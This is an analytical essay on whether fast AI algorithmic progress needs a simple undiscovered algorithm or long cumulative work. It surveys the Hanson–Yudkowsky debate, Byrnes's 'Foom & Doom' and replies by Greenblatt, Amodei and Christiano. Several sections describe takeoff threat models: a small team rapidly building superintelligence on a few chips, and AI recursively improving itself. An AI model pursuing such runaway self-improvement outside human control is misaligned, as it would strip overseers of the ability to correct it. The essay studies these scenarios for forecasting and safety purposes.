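# How much work fast progress in AI algorithms takes, and the view that a simple, powerful algorithm is waiting to be found

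## What the disagreement is about

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in the methods people use to build AI systems, as opposed to the chips they run on. It lets developers reach the same ability with less computing power, or more ability with the same computing power. AI researchers disagree about how much work such progress takes. Some expect the next large advance to come from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found yet and that will need little further work to become very powerful once it works at all. Others expect large gains only from a long series of separate improvements, or from more computing power and data.

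This argument was part of a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, about whether one small team could build a system that overtakes everyone else's. The wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence* quotes Hanson as saying that they disagreed about "the lumpiness and number of key insights" that a generally capable AI would need. Steven Byrnes made the case for a simple algorithm again in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), when most of the field was focused on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

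People care about this question largely because the answer affects how takeoff would go, meaning the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. If turning a first working version into a very powerful one takes little work, a small group could do it quickly and with little warning. If it takes thousands of people many years, outsiders will probably see it coming, and competitors will have systems nearly as good.

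### Algorithm, model, data and hardware

A simple program can learn to predict house prices from floor area. It starts with an arbitrary price per square metre, uses it to predict the price of a house that has already sold, and compares the prediction with the real price. It then adjusts the price per square metre a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats the process with the next house. These instructions are the learning algorithm. The final price per square metre, say $3,000, is the trained model. The list of past sales is the data, and the computer is the hardware.

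A large language model is made in much the same way, except that the program predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts billions of numbers (the model's parameters) instead of one. People write the learning algorithm, and training sets the parameters, so a short algorithm can produce an enormous model that is very hard to understand. When Byrnes and others claim that intelligence rests on a simple algorithm, they mean the learning algorithm, and they can accept that what it learns is complicated.

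Researchers who measure progress use the word "algorithm" broadly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses it to cover the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the rule for adjusting the parameters, the schedule for shrinking those adjustments, and even how to split a computing budget between a larger model and more text.

Published rates of "algorithmic progress" often include a good deal of improvement in data. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, name algorithms, data and computing power as three separate drivers of AI. But most measurements compare models built years apart, and the newer model usually had better text to learn from as well as better methods, so the gain from the text is counted as algorithmic. For this reason, a newsletter essay from the research group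 Epoch AI uses the term "software progress" and calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, though the latter remains the usual term.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. For a language model, it grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly during 2022, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Byrnes cites.

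Counting operations makes it possible to measure how the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls over time. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts photographs into categories. By 2019, researchers could train a network to the same accuracy with 44 times fewer operations, which works out as a halving every 16 months. Hardware improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over those years. Multiplied together, the two gains would have cut the cost of training by a factor of about 480. These figures cover only training. Running a finished model also takes computation, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) treats the two separately, as anyone comparing published rates has to.

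Researchers compare two methods using the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson and colleagues introduced in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). If method A needs C operations to reach some score and method B needs C/f operations to reach the same score, the gain of B over A is f.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave an example with f = 2, which Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). With the old method, a score of 40% on a coding task costs $10 million and a score of 60% costs $100 million. With the new method, the same scores cost $5 million and $50 million. If the price of computing doesn't change, half the money buys half the operations. Here f is constant because the cost falls by the same factor for the small run and the large one. Equivalently, a company that still spends $100 million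 now gets a result that would have cost $200 million before. Researchers call the product of f and the real training compute "effective compute".

The value of f isn't necessarily constant. Gundlach and colleagues write it as f(C) because some methods help more in larger training runs. This dependence on scale matters a great deal in the history of language models.

Researchers commonly estimate f in two ways. Davidson and colleagues search published results for a smaller model that uses a new technique and outperforms a larger model without it. The ratio between the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain. Gundlach and colleagues train small models themselves, change one component at a time, and count the operations each version needs to reach a fixed score. Published models are the ones people use, but they differ in more than the technique under study, and companies often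 keep training details secret. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) acknowledges this weakness in its own estimates. A controlled experiment avoids that problem but covers only the model sizes a research group can afford to train.

The measure also works only when both methods can reach the same result. If the old method could never reach it, however long it ran, f is undefined. Byrnes lists several changes to language models that are hard to express as efficiency gains, including the ability to handle images as well as text and training on people's ratings of the model's answers. Algorithms could therefore improve in important ways even when the measured rate of progress is low.

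### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says that intelligence is "simple" may mean that the finished algorithm is short, that it will be easy to find, or that improving it from its first working version to its best will take little work. The wiki page on the "secret sauce" adds further questions, such as whether people could understand the algorithm, and whether intelligence is a single technology, like a car, or an umbrella term for many, like a city. Someone can think intelligence is simple in one of these ways but not in others.

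An algorithm's simplicity can be defined fairly cleanly as the length of the shortest program that does the job, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. That length is a poor guide to how hard the algorithm is to find. For example, the number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. The answer takes four digits to write down and a minute to check, yet someone who tries the primes in order fails 22 times before getting to 83. For much longer numbers, the answer still fits on a few lines, but the search can be too long for any computer to finish.

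Byrnes gives wheels on suitcases as an everyday example of a simple idea that could have come many years earlier, though people may never have looked for it. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which was still unsolved when he wrote despite a long-standing $1 million prize. The hypothesis is a weaker parallel because the question is short, but the analogy with AI requires a short solution. Byrnes suggested only that a proof might turn out to be elegant in hindsight.

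A simple algorithm will not necessarily be found soon, though it is easy to assume so. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out a similar argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.) If a technology is simple, people might discover it in a small number of steps, perhaps one, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring a great deal of progress. But a small number of steps can still take a very long time. AI Impacts finds the argument weak for a different reason, which is that people have invented plenty of simple things but large jumps have been rare.

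That leaves the work after the discovery, which researchers count in person-years (the work one person does in a year). In the example of 83 and 97 there is none, since nobody can improve on the right answer. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Byrnes beneath the essay, granted that much of a modern language model has a simple core, which he thought a 30-page guide could explain. But getting from the early language models to the current ones still took many years of research and development. If Greenblatt is right, a short description of an algorithm is no evidence that developing it will take little work.

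Estimates of the work involved also depend a good deal on when the count begins. Byrnes starts counting when a new method is already doing something impressive that bears on general intelligence, and he thinks most of the labour comes before that point. Someone who starts from the first crude demonstration will count many more person-years for the same history.

### Three views

The **simple-core view** is that general intelligence rests on a fairly simple algorithm that needs little further work once someone has found it and got it working. Byrnes holds this view and expects the algorithm to come from a new paradigm, meaning a different broad family of methods, rather than from refining language models.

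On the **many-improvements view**, large gains come from a long series of separate improvements that are hard to find and combine. As Byrnes describes this view, the improvements take many thousands of person-years to discover and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

On the **quick-ceiling view**, people soon get close to the best a method can do on the hardware and data they have, so later gains come from better hardware, more data or a new method. Byrnes loosely associates this view with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and mostly shares it.

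The views can be combined. Byrnes, for example, holds that the core algorithm is simple and that improvements to it will quickly reach a ceiling. A person can also think that language models improved through many small steps and that their successor will not. The views conflict directly when one predicts many improvements and the other predicts a quick ceiling for the same method on fixed hardware and data, because a large stock of undiscovered savings either remains or doesn't. The conflict weakens when the hardware changes. New chips bring new inefficiencies, so engineers may keep making many real improvements just to stay as close to the ceiling as they were the year before.

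Greenblatt accepts that language models have a simple core, but he does not hold the simple-core view, which includes the further claim that little work remains once the core is running.

### A large insight or a missing last piece

Progress is "lumpy" when a few large insights account for most of it. Many people who expect a sudden jump in AI imagine that a deep discovery will cause it. *Missing gear for intelligence*, another page of the same wiki, describes a different route to a jump, in which nearly everything is already in place but the machine does little until someone adds one last, small part. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the image of a machine that "becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". Yudkowsky, whom the wiki quotes on both sides of this distinction, observed that removing a few gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance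 by far more than 2%.

The difference matters for who gets there first. A deep insight might require an exceptional group, or a science of the mind that does not exist yet, while a missing gear could be found by whoever is slightly luckier than the rest. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued that the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann must have been built very much like a typical professor's, so a comparable improvement in an AI might need only a few design tweaks, which a relatively small project could find first. This is a fair argument about the step from a typical professor to von Neumann, but it gives no reason to think that the typical professor's brain, which Dai takes as given, would be easy to reproduce. Both camps cite the gap between chimpanzees and humans, but that gap is compatible with either one big innovation or minor changes to an ape brain.

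Results may jump without any new part. In AI Impacts' example, boats improve steadily, but a sailor can't reach the next island until they are good enough to make the crossing. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point with nuclear fission, where a reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one more, and grows if it leads to slightly more than one.

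AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity when it goes well beyond the past trend, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. In 2007, for instance, the best chess programs made a bit over five years' progress at once. Even a large, sudden insight may not cause a discontinuity. If computers are too weak to run the new algorithm well, ability will rise gradually as hardware gets cheaper.

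A threshold in usefulness may also not produce a large jump in value for money. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build such a gun, so buyers would get a far better weapon at a far higher price. But manufacturers can only spend in advance on a threshold they know about. AI developers can't do this if they don't know which piece their systems are missing, or that one is missing at all.

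## The case for a simple core that needs little further work

People usually associate the simple-core view with Yudkowsky, but his early work rejected the idea that intelligence is simple. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He blamed AI's failures up to then on the search for a single essence of intelligence, which he called "physics envy". Physicists sometimes find one equation that explains many phenomena, and AI researchers kept hoping to do the same for the mind, each time with a different key idea, such as logic or parallel processing.

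The mind Yudkowsky described in 2002 is a system of specialised parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body. Removing one could stop the whole mind from working, as removing the heart kills a person. He expected a successful project to start with crude versions of all the necessary parts, which together would make a complete but very stupid mind. The developers could then use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest. So he already had a route to rapid progress that didn't depend on the mind being simple.

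### What Yudkowsky argued in 2008 and 2013

By 2008 Yudkowsky's emphasis had changed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from their argument, and near the end Yudkowsky lists what he believes. He writes that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and that architecture is "mostly about deep insights". He used "architecture" to mean the know-how that lets a mind learn, such as knowing to look for causes. His example of a deep insight was the Bayes net, a diagram of which things directly influence which others, with probabilities attached. A program with a Bayes net for rain, sprinklers and wet grass can work out how likely it is that it rained, given that the grass is wet and the sprinkler was on. He contrasted this kind of knowledge with Cyc, a project that tries to give a computer common sense by feeding it a huge number of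 facts.

Yudkowsky gave little argument for this. At one point he asked himself how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is unavoidable detail, and said he had exhausted himself thinking about it. Hanson took the passage that followed to be his answer, but Yudkowsky replied that it wasn't. When he later listed his positions, he said he was doing so without justifying them. He did distinguish whether compact insights exist from whether a group of a given size could find them in a reasonable time.

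The closest thing to an argument is an analogy with alchemy. Alchemists memorised many things they could do with acid and found their goals very hard to reach. Chemistry became much easier once scientists understood what was going on, but they still had generations of work ahead of them. In another post from the same debate, Yudkowsky described progress in any one area as large leaps of insight followed by "a lot of slow incremental development". If AI follows that pattern, much work will remain after a deep insight.

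He also expected insight to make powerful computers unnecessary. In a comment he guessed that a desktop computer of 2008, or perhaps even of 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's, because evolution had produced a badly designed brain. He called this a very rough estimate that wasn't based on real numbers.

Language models, which are neural networks, are a problem for this part of Yudkowsky's case. He told an acquaintance that he was "emphatically not" using neural networks, because nobody understood how they solved problems. He also listed ways people persuade themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a computer that does as many operations per second as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it. He conceded that copying the brain in detail or simulating evolution would work eventually, but he made no such concession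 for neural networks. Developers have since made a great deal of progress by running neural networks on ever larger computers, with a poor understanding of what the networks learn. A better method may still exist, but developers clearly didn't need it to make this progress.

Yudkowsky mentioned one other AI researcher with a related view, Peter Cheeseman. Cheeseman apparently thought that a general AI would mostly fail until all its parts were in place and would then change about as much as apes did when they became human. Yudkowsky believed that Cheeseman had reached this idea before they met. The idea is about the effect of adding the last missing part, so it doesn't imply that the parts are few or simple.

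In the debate, Yudkowsky expected a sudden takeoff mainly because an AI could improve itself. He explained this with a bond that pays $10 a year. An investor who spends the interest has received y = 10t dollars after t years, so the total grows in a straight line. An investor who buys more bonds with each payment has a sum that grows in proportion to its size, dy/dt = m·y, where m is the interest rate. A starting sum of 1 then grows exponentially, as y = e^(m·t). Human researchers who improve an AI are like the investor who spends the interest, since their own brains stay the same, while an AI that improves itself is like the one who reinvests it.

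Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could solve such equations for a real AI. He concluded that a system working on itself should either stall or take off, because anything in between would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He gave examples of stalling. A program that makes other programs run faster can rewrite itself once and gain perhaps 50% in speed, but then it can't improve itself further. EURISKO, a program that could change its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped making progress.

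Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) turned this into an open research problem. He borrowed the letter k from nuclear fission, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In AI, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If k is below one, progress fizzles out. A k slightly above one would look like ordinary economic growth, only faster, and a k far above one would be an explosion. As an example of k below one, suppose an AI doing w units of work on itself gains only log(w) in ability. Using base-10 logarithms, 1,000,000 units of work gain it 6. If it adds those 6 units to its work, its gain rises only to about 6.000003, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.

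He favoured the explosion, partly on the evidence of human evolution, but acknowledged that researchers didn't have a good understanding of how hard it is to improve a general AI. A large k doesn't require a simple core. A system with thousands of complicated parts could improve itself quickly as long as each improvement made the next one easier. Much of Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff therefore doesn't depend on a simple algorithm. He wrote in 2008 that it would count against him to some degree if programmers pushed an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability. Language models have developed in roughly that way. In a later TED talk, he guessed that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in essentially every field, would arrive after zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all language models.

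### Byrnes's argument

*Foom & Doom 1* argues for simplicity much more directly. Byrnes, who studies how an AI modelled on the brain might work, believes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. His main evidence is the human brain, because the instructions for building it must fit in a fairly small genome. He also thinks that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. Some neuroscientists have long thought so, and *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the idea to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform structure. In 2002, Yudkowsky cited the cortex as evidence of complexity, because anatomists divide it into 52 distinct areas on each side.

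Byrnes thinks the makers of language models are working around the missing core with enormous amounts of computing power and labour. He doubts that even much more of both will get them to superintelligence, though he doesn't argue for this in the essay and says he could be wrong. If language models reach superintelligence first, a simpler algorithm may still exist, but finding it will no longer matter much for takeoff.

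Byrnes thinks that even people who expect superhuman AI soon underestimate it. He says that nobody will have to do research and development (R&D) to fit AI to each new job. Many economists assume that people will have to do this work, and researchers who focus on language models often reply that AI will do it instead. Byrnes points out that 8 billion people share roughly one brain design, and that a person can learn to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours without any change to that design. He expects one AI design to be able to pick up engineering or robotics in the same way.

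A commenter on the essay argued that how an AI acquires a skill hardly matters if the process is quick and cheap. Byrnes answered with the example of running a restaurant. To teach an AI to do this, someone who thinks in terms of language models would probably collect emails and files from many successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for the AI to practise in. Human restaurant owners don't learn that way. Collecting such data can be slow or expensive, and sometimes the data don't exist.

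Byrnes guesses that an AI with human ability and speed could run on about one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home gaming computer, and could be trained from scratch on the same chip. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. Another commenter estimated that a human brain does very roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computation in a lifetime, and that this much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025. Byrnes's estimate is a fifteenth as much compute, so at the same prices the training run would cost around $13,000.

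He bases the estimate on his opinions about what the brain computes, and defends it elsewhere. In the essay itself, he argues only that different methods can turn computing power into ability at very different rates. For example, a 2020 paper on language models found different curves for transformers and for LSTMs, an older kind of network. So nobody can work out how much computing power an unknown algorithm would need by extending the curve for language models. This doesn't support his low estimate, however, because an unknown algorithm could also need more.

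In his most unusual claim, Byrnes guesses that it will take 0–30 person-years of R&D to get from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence. His upper estimate for how long this will take is two years, in which fifteen people could do thirty person-years of work. At the lower end, a single training run might cross both thresholds within a week. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a rapid takeoff by language models, the same step takes millions of person-years, more than 30,000 times Byrnes's upper figure.

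Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new method was probably 5 to 25 years away. He starts counting person-years only once the method is helping with AI research, opening up large commercial opportunities, or visibly intelligent in some other way. Before that, he expects it to be niche, with a few enthusiasts and perhaps some minor commercial uses. He compares this stage to probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty, which beats other methods on a few tests but is ignored by most people.

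**Why the method would look unimpressive until it was nearly finished.** Language models learn mostly by imitating human text. Byrnes thinks this gives them a lot of ability quickly, because people have already done the hard thinking, but that it's unclear how to get far beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work most things out for itself. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained without any grammatical text would not start producing it.

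A learner of this kind gets no early boost from imitating people. To do useful intellectual work at all, it has to be able to form concepts, notice when it is confused and find out what it doesn't know. Byrnes can't think of any obstacle to superintelligence that wouldn't also stop a brain-like system from getting that far. Once it has reached human understanding on its own, he expects more training and a trivial amount of extra R&D to take it further, as happened with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Developers could also give it more neurons than a person has, run it faster, make it more curious, or copy it and combine what the copies learn.

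Someone who expects gradual progress can reply that developers might use speed, size and copying earlier, to make up for flaws in a system that is still below human level. Byrnes, who connects this reply with Christiano, accepts that any one easy source of ability may get used up early, but he thinks they can't all be. If progress is gradual, he argues, something must be holding it back. He asks what problem could let the method do impressive things and still keep it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He also points to some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. He thinks that once people understood in outline how the brain works, they could quickly search these papers for any tricks they still lacked.

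Byrnes's demand for a bottleneck is reasonable, but one possible answer is that thousands of small problems together hold progress back. He raises this possibility in a footnote and refers readers back to his case for a simple core, so the demand adds little for anyone who doubts that the core is simple. In July 2026 he added a note about language models, which seem to be a counterexample. Many people believe they improved through a long series of savings worth several orders of magnitude. Byrnes considers that account somewhat misleading, and he attributes what is true in it to language models' heavy use of data and computing power, which a brain-like system wouldn't share.

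### A fast takeoff without self-improvement

Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on an AI improving itself, and he explains why with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The rate at which an AI's intelligence grows equals the "optimization power" that people or machines apply to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. If AI researchers increase the optimization power a hundredfold while improvements become ten times harder to find, progress speeds up by a factor of ten. It speeds up just as much if the optimization power stays constant and the next improvements are ten times easier to find. People who expect language models to take off quickly usually have something like the first case in mind, while Byrnes has the second in mind.

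Byrnes also expects self-improvement, but thinks it would only cut a little off the end of an already short period. Yudkowsky, by contrast, put a lot of weight on AI becoming much better than people at AI research. Byrnes replies that an AI can only get that good through an ability to figure things out that works in every other field too. By then it would already be something like a million very fast copies of John von Neumann, and the part of AI's development that people argue about would be over. Yudkowsky also called the brain a haphazard product of "idiot evolution" and expected good designers to do far better, while Byrnes thinks understanding the brain's main algorithm is enough.

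Byrnes disagrees with those who have suggested that language models will discover the new method themselves, after a steady speed-up of AI research. In his 2025 essay, he expected them to remain useful tools for researchers, like Google or PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. This prediction depends on his belief, which he states without argument, that language models will never be good enough to do research on their own.

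Byrnes's second answer is that he worries less about who makes the discovery than about what happens afterwards, when a few people with a few chips could build something far more capable than anything before it.

### The exchange with Greenblatt

Greenblatt bases his reply to *Foom & Doom 1* on the observation that people nearly always build a poor version of a technology before a good one. He expects early brain-like systems to be inefficient, so they would first become useful in very large data centres. He thinks someone will use a large cluster of chips to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers may also combine the new method with language models, which would make the change even more gradual.

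Greenblatt's scenario includes the bottleneck that Byrnes asked for. Greenblatt imagines a first version that needs 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts, though it would already beat them at some specific tasks. Reaching the brain's efficiency would take a lot of algorithmic progress, and in the meantime developers would be limited by how quickly they could buy chips or factories could make them. A thousandfold saving means halving the computation needed about ten times, which would take a little over 13 years at the rate Hernandez and Brown measured for image recognition, one halving every 16 months. A new, inefficient method could well improve much faster than that, but thirty person-years would be very little work for a factor of 1,000 unless a few changes accounted for most of the saving.

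Greenblatt cited the long development of language models as evidence against the link between simplicity and speed. He also thinks that the brain is a good deal more complex than a language model. Byrnes replied that people tend to overstate the brain's complexity. When he began to write a response on language models, he realised that he didn't know what their algorithmic progress had consisted of, and asked for a list. Greenblatt answered that much of that progress is secret and that nobody understood the improvements after GPT-3 very well. This exchange led to Byrnes's later study of that history.

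They also disagreed about imitation. Greenblatt argued that nearly every method allows some mix of imitation and learning by trial and error. People imitate far less than language models do, but a brain-like system might do better if its developers adapted it to learn from a vast amount of human text as well. It would then become useful earlier, at a lower level of ability, and progress through the human range would be smoother.

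Byrnes answered with a thought experiment. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she says "huh?". If a module in her brain made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up, as a language model would, he thinks she would understand less. He doesn't object to Alice learning to predict what Bob would say, because she can use a prediction without acting on it. Greenblatt replied that if data from people helps a system at all, whether we call that imitation or prediction, early versions can get further with it. That seems right, since the pace of takeoff depends on how useful the early versions are, not on how they learned.

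Byrnes also defended his claim by writing that it doesn't apply to a mixed system while that system is no better than existing language models, because he counts only the work between a system first doing something language models can't and reaching superintelligence. This is consistent, but it makes the figure of 0–30 person-years less informative. Each time language models improve, the new method has to do more before the count begins, so the remaining gap shrinks even if the new method hasn't changed. If language models came close to superintelligence, almost any successor would fit the figure, including one that had taken decades of work.

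Byrnes compared language models to the older programs that played the board game Go, and the new method to AlphaGo, which beat the best human players. Greenblatt thought this comparison helped his own side. It suggests that language models will automate a substantial part of human work first, and that the new method will then take a year or two and vast computing resources to overtake the best people, rather than arriving suddenly on a few chips in someone's basement.

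He also gave rough probabilities for sudden progress. He saw about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. This estimate assumes that nobody is deliberately holding back. He put the chance of a sudden algorithmic jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% before very advanced superintelligence. He thought many people who work on AI safety take the possibility of such a jump too lightly.

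The enormous investment in AI moved him further towards a gradual takeoff, roughly doubling the odds he gave it. People who expected gradual progress had predicted that early systems would attract large sums, while the small-team story implied nothing in particular about investment. An update of this size would take someone from even odds to two to one in favour of a gradual takeoff, but someone who had favoured the small team by twenty to one would still favour it by ten to one.

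### Twenty innovations instead of one

Another commenter beneath the essay made the objection without relying on language models. The brain's algorithm might consist of 20 innovations, each hard to work out and each making an AI somewhat smarter. Twenty innovations would easily fit in the genome, so its small size doesn't rule this out. Evolution could only keep changes that helped at the time, which suggests that each innovation is useful without the others. A project that found a few of them might have an AI that worked but was extremely expensive, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker. The project would need a lot more research to find the rest.

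Byrnes answered that a brain-like system would become impressive only when it was almost complete, because the essential parts are also needed to reach that earlier threshold. The commenter accepted that this story was coherent but asked why anyone should believe it over one with a lot of work before the threshold and a lot more after it. Byrnes's replies don't really settle this. He expects little work at the end because he thinks the essential parts have to arrive together, and the commenter had just given a reason to think they don't.

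Two other replies in the same discussion are better. The commenter himself raised the first, that one of the 20 innovations could be worth far more than the others even if they all help. Someone else pointed out that engineers developed the steam engine from simpler machines that each worked, but that a person who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. AI researchers who copy the brain might be in that position. But the example only supports Byrnes if researchers copy a finished design. Those who invent their own versions along the way, as most AI researchers do, would be more like the original engineers.

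### Deep learning as the simple algorithm

Some people accept that intelligence has a simple core but think researchers have already found it in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which is how developers make language models. One commenter on Byrnes's essay listed what goes into a language model: a mechanism that relates each piece of a text to the others, some standard layers of artificial neurons, a rule for adjusting them, and a very large amount of data. This is already quite simple, and the commenter suspected that people refuse to count it because they compare it with the brain's unknown algorithm, which they can imagine to be as elegant as they like.

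The same commenter pointed out that researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, among them RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which work about as well. If such different designs perform about the same, they probably share a limit, and most of the gains must come from making them larger. The commenter also quoted Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist who works on AI, as writing that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

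A reply to this comment pointed out that the shared limit could be a limit of deep learning as a whole, in which case a different approach might get past it. The alternatives don't show which explanation is right, but they fit the quick-ceiling view fairly well. If that view is right, people should soon run out of large gains from redesigning the network and have to look for them in hardware and data.

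Another commenter, who had built models of the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help select actions), took a position between this one and Byrnes's. To this commenter, the cortex and a transformer seemed to do roughly the same kind of thing, building a large model that predicts the world. Language models might then be missing some equivalent of the older regions beneath the cortex, and AGI would be a language model with those parts added. Byrnes instead thinks that the missing insight is in the cortex, and that researchers already know about the other components and use them where they help.

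If the simple algorithm is deep learning, it still needed a lot of further work. Artificial neural networks were decades old when language models became useful, and developers then spent years and very large sums improving those models. Someone who accepts this version of the view can still expect rapid progress from more computing power or from AI that does its own research. But this version does not support Byrnes's estimate of thirty person-years.

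## The case for long cumulative work, or for more computing power

### Hanson's thousands of small insights

Hanson opened his side of the 2008 debate with an imaginary business plan (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky). A company called UberTool has picked out a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them in secret until it is productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that sets of tools do sometimes improve each other quickly, but that these bursts usually run out. He counted at most three such bursts in human history that substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

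The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, email, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text that the web later used. Engelbart understood what computers could do long before most people and had a skilled team for many years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had never made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools.

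Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Besides a few key insights, most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use the tools. If AI is like this, a small team with the right central idea still lacks most of the insights it needs and has no special advantage in finding them.

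Yudkowsky replied that human brains took over the world while Engelbart's team didn't, and that the difference was largely in how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. The distinction is reasonable, since a better mouse doesn't make the engineers who use it any cleverer. Engelbart's story is good evidence that useful tools need many insights, but weaker evidence about how quickly a self-improving machine could find them.

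Hanson also thought that much of what a mind needs is knowledge. In "I Heart Cyc" he defended Cyc, a hand-built store of facts that Yudkowsky considered the wrong approach. He sided with Douglas Lenat, who started Cyc after writing EURISKO and who thought AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. On this view, a clever design can't replace the long work of accumulating content. By 2021 Yudkowsky counted GPT-3, an early large language model, among the results that had refuted Hanson, because one system could do so many different things. That seems too strong, because GPT-3 became so general by learning from a huge amount of human writing, which is accumulated content even though nobody had to type it in fact by fact.

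Hanson also listed more than a dozen factors that affect how far the leading competitor gets ahead. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks if competitors can learn from each other's work. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival. The pioneers of farming and industry did not get nearly so far ahead, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. So even if AI did depend on one large insight, the team that found it might not keep its lead for long.

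### The gains that AI companies find

Amodei's account of work inside AI companies resembles Hanson's picture. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he wrote that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", his term for roughly what other researchers call compute-equivalent gains. Small ones of about 1.2× are frequent, medium ones of about 2× appear sometimes, and very large ones of about 10× appear every once in a while. Some are changes to the model's design, and others are more efficient ways of running it on the chips.

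These gains multiply. Four improvements of 1.2× together give about 2.1×, so a year with four of those and one of 2× would cut costs by a little over 4×. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the yearly rate was about 4×, a figure Byrnes disputes. A 2020 paper from Amodei's team had suggested 1.68× a year, which matches the rate Hernandez and Brown measured.

This gives the many-improvements view some support, but less than it first seems to. It takes about thirteen improvements of 1.2× to equal one of 10×. Five years of progress at 4× a year comes to roughly 1,000×, which three tenfold gains would also produce. Amodei doesn't say how many tenfold gains there have been, so most of the progress could have come from a handful of large ideas, with small ones adding the rest.

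Amodei used the trend to explain DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and cost much less to train. At 4× a year, a model as good as the American ones should have cost three or four times less by then. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by a factor of about two, so a training cost eight times lower would have been normal. He thought the actual saving was at most that large, and that the main new development was a Chinese company getting there first. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play the achievement down. But he is right that the next step in a steady trend can look like a breakthrough to people who haven't been following it.

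He also explained why better algorithms haven't reduced the demand for chips. Companies value a more intelligent model so much that they spend whatever they save on training one. Efficiency and computing power therefore tend to grow together, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much each has contributed.

### Christiano's argument from competition

Christiano's case for gradual progress, made in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", doesn't depend on counting insights. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the essay revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones. The basic argument is that a poor version usually comes before a good one, a point Greenblatt later made against Byrnes, and that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would have nearly as big an impact. The world will therefore have changed a great deal before anyone builds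 the incredibly powerful one. Christiano thought this argument had a very good record with past technologies, and named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

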